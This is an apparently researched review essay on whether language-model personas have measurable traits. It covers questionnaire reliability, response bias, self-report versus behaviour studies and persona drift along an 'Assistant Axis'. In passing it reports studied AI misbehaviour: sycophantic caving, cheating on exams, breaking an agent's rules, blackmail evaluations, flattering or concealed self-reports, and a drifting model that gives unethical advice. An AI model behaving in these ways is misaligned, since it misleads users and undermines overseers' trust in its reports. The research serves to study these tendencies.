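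To find out which of the two profiles was better, Sandhan and colleagues had the GPT models play 32 fictional characters, from Harry Potter and elsewhere, and compared the scores with human ratings of the same characters. GPT-4-Turbo's average error was 6.67 without history and 6.42 with it, while choosing answers at random gave 8.21. History brought the role-play slightly closer to the human ratings, but much of the error remained.

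### Comparing wording with the persona itself

Before rejecting a questionnaire because rewording changes the answers, we need to know whether wording matters more than the persona. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 13 small models of up to 14 billion parameters. The study used five personas and five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the statement (taken from the PERSIST rewordings) and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1–5 or A–E. Switching between two prompts with the same meaning moved a model's distribution of answers by between half a point and one point on average.

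In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols shifted answers more than rewording the statement or persona did. For many statements, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation than the choice among the five personas. The choice of persona mattered more in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters it explained less than the irrelevant changes for some statements. These results call for caution because, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge, the persona descriptions may have contained too little about personality to produce distinct answers. A description such as "an extremely quarrelsome person" would presumably have had a larger effect relative to the answer symbols.

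In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) found a related instability outside personality tests. They had models adopt 41 personas, including a biologist, a lawyer and a religious person, and answer multiple-choice questions in subjects such as history, mathematics and medicine. They tested each persona in 48 settings, which combined four wordings of the persona, four wordings of the task and three temperatures. One would expect a biologist persona to answer biology questions reliably, and a persona's race to make no difference to its answers in mathematics.

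The average accuracy of the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, typically differed by only 1.6 percentage points between two settings. Yet of the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it missed 53% in at least one other. Even a small error rate can produce a figure this high over 48 settings. If the settings were independent, a model with a 98.5% chance of answering a question correctly in each one would miss it at least once about 52% of the time. It is more telling that the best and worst personas for the same task changed between settings. Changing how the task was stated caused more instability than changing the temperature, and larger models were generally more stable. The study did not measure trait scores, so it is evidence about how wording affects enacted expertise, not agreeableness or any other trait.

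### Why other researchers found high reliability

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They judged the scores reliable and valid in larger models with *instruction tuning*, post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each of the 18 models they tested received 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies (such as "I like to remodel homes") with five introductions and five versions of the answer scale. They presented every statement separately, so the order of the statements could not affect the scores.

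Reliability here means *internal consistency*, or how closely the answers to different statements about one trait go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* statements with an average correlation of *r* between them,

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Nine statements with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.9, which most psychologists would call excellent. Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, had an alpha in the mid to high 0.90s on average. PaLM 62B, the same model without the tuning, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67.

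This is compatible with PERSIST. Tosato and colleagues tested whether the same statement gets the same answer when the surrounding text changes, while Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether answers to different statements about a trait rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. Suppose one biography raises all nine agreeableness answers by a point and another lowers them all by a point. Alpha will be high because the answers move together, even though the trait score differs by two points between them. Alpha requires some variation between prompts, so it would be undefined for a model that gave the same set of answers under all 1,250.

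Serapio-García and colleagues also tested *validity*, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Scores on two Big Five questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90 in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but about zero in Llama 2 70B before instruction tuning and 0.82 after it. In models of 62 billion parameters and above, agreeableness scores were related to scores on an aggression questionnaire much as they are in people. These are good results, but the study mostly checked questionnaire scores against other questionnaires. A model that has learned which descriptions of people go together could pass such checks without behaving accordingly. In the one exception, prompts that set a trait to a high or low level also changed the social media posts that the models wrote.

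Another favourable finding comes from Huang and colleagues, who, according to the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), tested models in 2,500 combinations of instructions, wordings, languages, answer labels and orders. Sandhan and colleagues describe the result as largely robust to such changes.

### Consistent answers that do not measure the trait

A model can also be consistent for the wrong reason. If it tends to agree with whatever it reads, its answers will resemble one another whatever the questionnaire is about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this *response bias* from traits in 56 models. They wrote each answer *x* as

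x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ the level of the trait, *b* the bias and ε random noise. The sign *k* is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one such as "Tends to find fault with others". Take a model with no leaning on the trait (θ = 3) and a bias of one point towards agreeing. It answers 4 to everything. Someone who asks only ordinary statements will conclude that it is agreeable, and someone who asks only reversed ones will conclude the opposite.

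Agreeable people give high answers to ordinary statements and low answers to reversed ones, so the two averages should correlate negatively across people. A bias raises or lowers both averages, which makes the correlation positive. If ρ is the correlation, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among nearly 21,000 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Over all five traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

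The calculation measures only differences between models, so it would not detect a trait that all models share equally. But the models' estimated trait levels tended to be near the midpoint, which makes a strong shared trait less likely in this group. The bias was smaller in proprietary models, though still larger than in the average person.

Meyer and colleagues also found that internal consistency (alpha) depended almost entirely on the questionnaire's design. Across 29 scales and tasks, it correlated at −0.95 with the share of reverse-scored items. Alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 when nearly all items were scored in the same direction, but fell to about zero when the two directions were balanced. They therefore want researchers to re-examine published reliability figures.

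I would expect the figures of Serapio-García and colleagues to survive this better than most, were it not for one difference in design.

Their main questionnaire has nearly as many reversed statements as ordinary ones. On such a questionnaire, a bias towards agreeing pushes the two sets of scores in opposite directions and lowers alpha, so bias alone can hardly produce values above 0.9. But their variation came from giving one model many biographies, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared many models without assigned personas. A model could portray an agreeable persona coherently and still have no clear trait level of its own.

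Newer models do at least answer in recognisable ways. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times each in Chinese and in English. A classifier correctly identified which model had produced the answers about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its accuracy was still up to 78% when it was trained on answers in one language and tested on answers in the other. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports fairly stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than symptoms of disorders.

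However, a stable signature need not consist of traits. The classifier identified the model correctly 67–78% of the time using only which questions it had failed to answer, and a stable bias would also help identify a model. Shao and colleagues conclude that the profiles depend on the prompt but are not arbitrary products of it.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can also make answers steadier without making them more accurate. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 2,100 essays by people whose Big Five traits were known. The variability of the models' questionnaire answers fell by roughly 15–33%, whether they answered in numbers, words or letters. The researchers then asked the models to take on each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits, and checked whether the questionnaire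 scores matched. Guessing would match about one of the 32. The best result was three, from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned. The researchers calculated variability across the 32 combinations, so part of the drop may have occurred because the trained models answered more alike whichever combination they were asked for.

### From an unreliable test to a missing trait

Experiments with reordered and reworded questions can show that a questionnaire is unreliable for a given model. They can't show by themselves that the model lacks the trait, because the same results would appear if it had the trait and the questionnaire measured it badly. Similarly, a person still has a weight even if a broken bathroom scale shows a different number each time they step on it.

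The comparison with weight favours the realist a little too much. We can find out that people have weight in many other ways, but for many models the questionnaire was the main reason to attribute the trait. If the questionnaire is unreliable, we lose that reason, much as in form (a) of the argument against persona realism. An interpretivist may also count the answers themselves as behaviour. On that view, a model that calls itself critical or uncritical depending on the answer symbols lacks one small part of what would make it agreeable.

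Unreliable scores also affect any attempt to check them against conduct. In the standard theory of testing, the correlation that researchers observe between a score and a behaviour is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, from 0 to 1. If a trait had a true correlation of 0.6 with giving way to users, and researchers measured the behaviour perfectly but the trait with a reliability of only 0.25, they would observe a correlation of 0.3. A weak link between questionnaires and conduct, such as Han and colleagues found, can therefore come partly from a bad questionnaire. The reliability that matters here is stability across wordings, and a high alpha does not guarantee it.

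## Experiments comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

A *self-report* is what a model says about its own traits or future behaviour, for example in a personality questionnaire. Some researchers have also asked models about specific actions or preferences and then measured what the models did, because an unreliable questionnaire can hide a real link between self-reports and behaviour. The correlations they found range from about zero to above 0.9, and tend to be highest when the question closely resembles the behaviour.

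### Human traits and tasks from psychology

Han and colleagues gave models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, or self-control in pursuing goals. In six small models, post-training made most trait scores steadier. After post-training, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as it does in people. To test whether such coherent scores predict behavior, the researchers gave several tasks adapted from psychology to twelve post-trained models, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

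In a card game, the model is told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose points, then decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Turning over more counts as taking more risk. In a test of social bias, the model pairs names from two groups with words such as "good" and "bad". In the honesty test, the model answers factual questions, rates its confidence and later rates it again. The researchers compare the first rating with the model's accuracy and with the second rating. In the sycophancy test, the model gives its view on a moral dilemma with no right answer, then sees the dilemma again alongside a user's opposite opinion, and switching sides counts as sycophantic.

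Han and colleagues based their predictions on research on people, which shows, for instance, that extraverted people tend to take more risks and agreeable people tend to conform more. For each model and task, they estimated how behaviour changed with each self-rated trait and checked whether the effect had the same sign as in people, which would happen half the time by chance.

About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in humans. Chance alone would make about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so the self-reports may have been related to behavior, but the human findings did not predict the direction of that relation. Larger models matched the human direction more often, in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the last figure was clearly above chance.

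This analysis can miss a trait that a model has. Within each model, the scores varied only because the researchers changed the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the temperature and the random seed. If a model rated itself as highly agreeable and gave way to users in every run, "agreeable" would describe it accurately, but the analysis would show no relation because neither measure varied.

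The persona experiment avoids this problem by changing the trait on purpose. Han and colleagues tested whether they could tell from a model's scores which runs had used the agreeable persona. The coefficient for self-rated agreeableness was 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 52 (e^3.95) that the persona was in use. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, an increase in the odds of about 3%, and was not significant. It reached 0.32 with one of the three ways of writing the persona. A self-regulation persona also changed the questionnaire scores but did not reliably change risk-taking.

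All twelve models are now old, and Han and colleagues left out reasoning models, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

In a follow-up paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, most of the same researchers point out that broad traits predict single actions only weakly, even in people (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026). They therefore used the Theory of Planned Behavior, a framework from psychology that asks about attitudes and intentions towards one particular act. They asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, instead of whether it was cautious in general.

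Eleven models answered such questions and then did the tasks in the same conversation. Their self-reports correlated with their behaviour at +0.67 for honesty, +0.47 for sycophancy and +0.22 for risk-taking. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour on the same three tasks at +0.07 at most. On the test of social bias, the correlation was −0.59, so runs in which a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to produce more stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Even so, a prediction based on the stated intention would have been wrong.

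In a shared conversation, though, a model may act consistently just because its earlier answers are still in the text. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only to +0.53, but for sycophancy it fell to −0.07. Across all tasks, only two models kept a clearly positive correlation, Claude 4.5 Haiku (+0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.66). The large Qwen model that had done best in the earlier study fell from +0.72 to −0.14. Persona prompts made self-reports more consistent across conversations, but they did not restore the correlation for any of the other nine models.

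### Is the self-report about this model?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, argue that earlier studies of self-knowledge lacked a baseline that predicts a model's behaviour without consulting the model. Such a baseline is needed to tell a model's self-knowledge from its general knowledge of AI assistants. Suppose a model says that it would abandon a correct answer more readily in philosophy than in arithmetic, and it does. If most chat models do the same, general knowledge would have been enough to make that prediction.

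Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating on an exam and conduct as an airline's service agent. In the sycophancy test, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each academic subject, and a user then insists that a different option is right. The measured rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model gives up. The model also predicts how often it would give way, and they correlate the predicted and measured rates across subjects, which rewards a model for ranking the subjects correctly. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject and so scored zero, because identical predictions give no ranking.

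One control is the same model's answers about "capable AI agents in general". The other is what the other models say about themselves. If a model has private information about its own tendencies, what it says about itself should predict its behaviour better than either control does. The table gives the average correlations with the model's measured behaviour.

| What the models saw | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
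|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Models' predictions improved when they saw the questions, but asking them about themselves gave no advantage. When models saw their own measured rates in other situations, their predictions reached a correlation of +0.19 with their behaviour, while an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same records. Blandfort and Pawar also found that, when a model saw the exact questions, its answers correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour best, at +0.53.

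If all models behaved alike, these comparisons would prove little, because a model would have nothing private to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated what share of the reliable variation in behaviour is specific to a model. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is then

1 − (r / c)²

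If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.8, for example, the share would be 0.44. The actual share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was 0.10 for cheating on the exam, 0.76 for demographic bias and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules.

The airline test therefore left the most room for self-knowledge, but the correlation was only +0.11 for models' answers about themselves, compared with +0.24 for other models' answers. Each of these correlations covers just seven situations, and the models saw only the start of a long interaction, so I would put more weight on the result for demographic bias. In that test, answers about the model itself and about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

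Blandfort and Pawar compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with six smaller models on four evaluations and found no clear evidence that the larger models know themselves better. The larger models' self-reports were only 0.02 more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When shown the exact questions, the larger models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32, but the larger models' answers fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from their training text, and that nothing in training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. If so, greater capability would improve the general picture without adding self-knowledge. The confidence interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit of scale. Across the twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting, the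 accuracy of self-reports tended to rise with capability, although not significantly (r = 0.48, p ≈ 0.12).

Asking a model about itself made its answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In a follow-up test of the smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI in general. Models seem to answer "would you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", but to answer a question about assistants with an estimate.

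Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting how strongly they favour answering "yes" regardless of the question, but the training also changed that tendency, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. Before the training, three of the four models predicted the tendency fairly well, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.76, even though the tendency hardly correlates across models. This result looks more like self-knowledge than anything in the main experiments and would be worth testing with the same controls.

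### Pledges of compliance and choices under pressure

A self-report can be right about the overall level of a behaviour even if it fails to rank situations. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,760 trials with three models in regulated fields of work. In each trial, the model first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose between courses of action in a particular case and faced an objection to its choice. A separate language model judged both the pledge and the final choice.

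Every model pledged strong commitment to the rules in every trial. In the standard condition, GLM-5.3-Flash then broke them in 6.2% of trials, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma 4 31B in 2.9%. Kang and colleagues call this a *say-do gap*. They warn that the pledge cannot show which model is safer, since all three gave the same one. Still, the pledges correctly predicted what the models did in 94–97% of these trials.

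Under Blandfort and Pawar's scoring, these pledges would get no credit, because a prediction that never varies can't produce a ranking. The prompt contained the rules in every trial, so predicting that models usually follow the rules in their prompt would have worked just as well, without any reference to character. In the standard condition, the prompt also described the agent as compliance-minded and included three invented memories of resisting pressure. These additions raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and had no clear effect on the other two models.

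The *belief-action gap* concerns information that a model has but does not act on. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had one model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. If *a* is the move it made and V(*a*) the value of where that move leads, the gap is

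max E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

where the maximum is over all possible moves *a*′, and E is the average over the situations the model might be in according to its estimated beliefs. The gap is zero when the model makes the best move by its own values and beliefs. On average it was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. In three failures that the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that its way was blocked and moved in that direction anyway.

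The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. They correctly predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The beliefs were also about a grid, not the model's character. Still, the three blocked moves show that a model can report a fact correctly and act against it. An accurate self-description could similarly fail to guide conduct.

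### Stated preferences that predict behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar cite several studies with more favourable results. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five frontier models repeatedly choose between two potential donation recipients, drawn from a set of 72. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused to give advice more often when the choice involved recipients they had ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

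The link was much weaker in tasks that did not ask for a recommendation. Slama and colleagues told five models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do slightly worse, and two showed no clear relation. Preferences made no detectable difference on complex agentic tasks.

The advice result is not very surprising, since stating a preference for a charity and recommending it to a user are nearly the same act. The refusals are better evidence for a preference that affects conduct. But this study lacks Blandfort and Pawar's control. If all five models like the same recipients, one model's preferences may predict another model's advice as well as its own. That would weaken the case for self-knowledge, but the preferences would still be useful for prediction.

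Other favourable studies infer values from choices instead of asking models to describe themselves. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) ranked each model's values by how it answered questions that let it express two different values. The rankings predicted the model's behaviour on new questions unrelated to safety, but not consistently. According to Slama and colleagues, Chiu and colleagues found in 2025 that the values models put first in dilemmas predicted results on a separate safety benchmark. Those correlations compare models with one another, so they do not show which situations will bring out a behaviour in a given model. Blandfort and Pawar list *AI Wellbeing* (Ren and colleagues, 2026) among the studies where stated preferences or values predict behaviour in some settings.

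Even consistent choices by a model may predict only more choices of the same kind. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to the choices of seven models correctly predicted 94% of further choices between similar outcomes, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues argue that part of the gap between stated and revealed preferences comes from the method, because making a model choose between just two options distorts the measurement of its preferences.

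### Lacking a trait and misreporting one

When a model's self-report fails to predict its behavior, the model may lack the trait, or it may have a trait that the self-report describes inaccurately. To tell which, researchers have to compare the model's behavior across situations. If its behavior in some situations predicts its behavior in others, the model has a stable tendency, regardless of its self-report. If not, the model may have no trait that a self-report could describe accurately.

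The follow-up by Kocielnik and colleagues contains an example of each. The models' biased pairings followed almost the same pattern with and without the questionnaire in the conversation (a correlation of +0.98), so the models had a stable tendency, but it ran opposite to their stated intentions. For sycophancy, the self-reports were fairly steady (+0.59), but the correlation between conduct with and without the questionnaire was −0.02, and for the large Qwen model it was −0.96. That reversal is hard to reconcile with a lasting level of sycophancy.

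*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) provides much broader evidence of misreporting. Zhao, Gao and colleagues sampled 27,803 records of 80 models carrying out tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue. They extracted 318 features from these records, including how often a model planned its next step and how often it used words like "we" and "please". They kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, carried over between tasks and differed between models, then used statistical analysis to reduce these to six traits. A *planful* model, for example, states what it will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most planful and GPT-5.1 among the least.

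The models' self-reports correlated only weakly with these traits. Self-rated conscientiousness correlated with planfulness at 0.12, and self-rated extraversion with an energetic style at 0.07. In people, self-reports usually correlate with matching behaviour at around 0.30, according to Zhao and colleagues. The models thus seem to have lasting tendencies that their questionnaire answers do not reveal.

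However, the traits match the Big Five only loosely. Zhao and colleagues' counterpart to agreeableness, *responsible*, measures whether a model writes as if it were working with the reader. A model could say "please" and "we" in every message and still refuse to give way. The tendencies may also be modest, since a feature could pass with an average correlation between tasks of only 0.3. Each model shows these tendencies across many tasks and software set-ups, so they may reflect the network's working style more than any one persona.

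Blandfort and Pawar's study also contains evidence that models lack some traits. They had a language model write new scenarios from the description of each behaviour, then measured what the tested models did in them. Conduct in these scenarios correlated with conduct in the original evaluations at +0.14. If a model's actions in similar situations predict its behaviour this poorly, even an honest and well-informed self-report might not predict it much better. However, the new scenarios may have lacked whatever triggers the behaviour. In an evaluation of extreme conduct such as blackmail, the correlation was +0.56, well above that of any self-report.

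*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about their preferences with their choices in games where self-interest conflicts with the common good. Models without a persona showed more concern for others and the environment in their answers than in the games, where they favoured their own payoff. With personas, a model's choices in one game generally predicted its choices in another at least as well as the persona's intended priorities did. Some tendency carried over between games, but neither the stated preferences nor the persona description fully described it.

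For a persona realist, a missing trait is a more serious problem than a misreported one, because it counts against the model having a stable trait profile. A misreported trait counts against descriptions based on self-reports, but observing the model's behaviour may still yield a better description. Steering, which changes behaviour by adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity, is another way to look for traits that self-reports miss, and it has sometimes reproduced human patterns.

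A model might also misreport a trait to conceal it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by asking models only *how many* behaviours on a list they would engage in, so they never had to admit to a particular one. Comparing counts with and without the sensitive behaviour should then reveal tendencies that models deny when asked directly. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. Asking in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, ended one model's flat denials on a test of misuse and raised its correlation to 0.47. The same wording did not work on the other models, so concealment may explain some cases but does not seem to be the general reason self-reports fail.

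## Experiments that change the situation or lengthen the conversation

If a persona is a lasting character, a trait measured in one setting should also appear in others and persist over many turns of conversation. But a change of setting, unlike a change of wording, can be a good reason to behave differently. People with stable personalities are still quieter in a library than in a bar. So before counting a change in a model's behaviour as a failed prediction, we need to know whether the situation gave it a good reason to change.

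### Random and lawful variation

Borrowing from personality research, *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behaviour as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is the stable level of a trait, s(X) the response to a situation X, and ε noise. Variation from s(X) is lawful, because it depends on the situation in a regular way. Variation from ε is random.

Suppose a model gives way to users in half of its conversations. It might do so at random, in which case its average rate describes the behavior fully. Or it might always give way on matters of taste and never on matters of fact. If we score giving way as 1 and holding firm as 0, the variance is 0.25 in both cases. In the first case the variance is all noise, but in the second it comes entirely from the situation, so someone who knows the rule can predict when the model will give way. "Agreeable" describes both models poorly, but only the second has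 a pattern that a better description could capture. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) suggests that much of the variation in models' personalities could be this kind of flexibility, which people also have.

To tell the two apart, researchers have to put a model in the same situation several times. Differences between identical runs are noise, and any further differences between situations are lawful. The rule they find for those further differences should predict behaviour in new situations. Otherwise, someone could add an exception to the description after every failure, which would be accommodation in White's sense.

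In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) applied this method to ten models, which rated over 100,000 words five times each on scales such as arousal and morality. On average, 17% of the variation in ratings came from particular models' stable reactions to particular words, rather than from noise or a general habit of giving high ratings. These reactions also formed a pattern across scales, since a model's unusual ratings on one scale were best predicted by its own unusual ratings on the others. Rating single words is very different from acting in character, though, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the reactions predict any other behaviour.

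A persona can also be too steady. *Personas Are Not People* cites a study of Reddit posts in which 72–74% of the variation in trait-related behaviour, including measurement noise, was within individuals. Models given personas did not reproduce the part of this variation that depended on context.

### New places and life events

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL. An agent framework is software that lets a model plan and carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers first measured each system under neutral conditions, then told it that it was in one of six places, such as a busy bar, or had recently experienced one of six life events, such as losing its job. Each trait was scored out of 60.

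The neutral scores hardly varied over five trials. Changes of place moved the plain models' scores by at most about 10 points, and often by much less, so Yu and colleagues call these shifts bounded. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, while the score of GPT-4o-mini, the model it ran on, typically fell by only about 2. A model's trait scores can therefore be fairly steady in plain chat but very unsteady when it runs as part of an agent, so it is risky to predict an agent's conduct from a test of the underlying model.

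Life events had larger effects on the plain models. After being told of a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored about 10 points lower on extraversion and 12 points higher on neuroticism. Most people would expect a divorce to have such effects, so the shifts look lawful. They may also show little more than instruction-following, because the prompt instructed the model to take the event into account, and a person asked to answer as someone newly divorced would also change their answers.

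The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini personas with high or low levels of each trait. The divorce raised neuroticism by up to 6 points in personas that started low and lowered it by almost 3 in those that started high. Yu and colleagues conclude that the assigned personality limits how a trait can change. However, neuroticism scores averaged 14 in the low personas and 55 in the high ones. Scores so close to the ends of the scale can move little except towards the middle, so part of this result may come from the questionnaire.

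An unrelated topic gives a character much less reason to change. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 models, all now old, chat about subjects such as chess or grammar before answering a questionnaire about values. Some models played characters from Tolkien's books. A character who cares more about tradition than another should still do so whatever the two have just been discussing. But even in the steadiest model, the rankings of the characters after two different topics correlated at only 0.43 on average, and longer conversations weakened the correlation. These low correlations count against a fixed profile, but noise would lower them just as a real influence of the topic would.

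### Self-ratings that outlast the behaviour

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personas fade during a conversation. Seven models played people with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), while a neutral partner asked simple questions for 18 turns. At three points, each model rated its own symptoms on a scale from 0 to 36. Three language models that had not seen the persona's description rated the transcript so far on the same scale. In a check on 20 shorter texts, such ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

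| Persona | Self-rating, turn 6 | Self-rating, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Weak symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-ratings barely changed, but observers' ratings of the strong and moderate personas fell. For the strong persona, they fell by 5.5 points in GPT 5.1 and only 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stable self-ratings are unsurprising because the persona description was still in the prompt, as it was for the agreeable personas of Han and colleagues. Models without a persona also rated themselves at about 15, although observers saw almost no symptoms in them.

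Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the decline. The conversation may have moved to subjects that gave symptoms less chance to show, the neutral partner did little to provoke them, and the observers may have averaged over a longer text. Averaging would lower a rating only if the later turns contained fewer symptoms. If the observers did weigh all turns equally, their ratings of the strong persona (17.5, then 15.3, then 14.0) imply a rating of about 13.1 for turns 7–12 alone and 11.4 for turns 13–18. The symptoms would then have faded more steeply than the table suggests.

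A change of subject is harder to rule out as an explanation for the decline. The decline would then be lawful, because the persona would still have the trait but fewer occasions to show it. Researchers could test this by introducing the same demanding situation early in some conversations and late in others.

### Repeatable scores that miss the patient

A persona may be inaccurate even if it never fades. Some of the same researchers had six models play five patients with eating disorders from published case reports (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026, *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*). The reports included the patients' scores on a clinical questionnaire, scored from 0 to 6. The researchers left these scores out of the prompts and gave the models the questionnaire about 50 times under each condition.

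The answers were extremely repeatable. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, the model gave exactly the same answer every time. But the models' average scores were between 0.7 and 1.8 points too high. The models came within about 0.4 points of the most severe patient's score of 5.25, but they gave the mildest patient, who had scored 2.64, between 4.08 and 5.37. They distinguished between patients on how strictly the patients restricted their eating, but on concern about weight and body shape they gave nearly every patient close to the maximum. Longer conversations didn't help, and in four of five models the scores moved slightly further from the real ones.

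Four of the models also played a healthy person and scored close to zero, so they were not just agreeing with every symptom. Haase and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a stereotype of eating disorders and lack a good representation of moderate cases. No actors or clinicians played the same patients, so we don't know whether people would exaggerate in the same way. The real patients' scores come from single measurements, but errors in those are unlikely to all go in one direction.

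For a persona realist, this failure is limited, because the character the model enacts can differ from the one the user's instruction describes, and the realist only has to defend descriptions of the enacted character. In the milder cases, the model is not portraying the particular patient described, but "the model is portraying a severe, stereotyped patient" predicts its answers very well.

### Drift away from the Assistant

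The Assistant persona can also weaken when nobody asks the model to play another character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models while the models played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and while they answered as the Assistant. The researchers subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for the Assistant to get a direction, which they called the *Assistant Axis*. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model's activity is to its usual state as the Assistant.

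Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one example, Qwen 3 32B was at first cautious about whether it was conscious. After the user kept pressing and mentioned that relatives were worried, it told the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

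This drift is largely predictable. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to move it away from its normal range, and practical questions tended to bring it back. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activity returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

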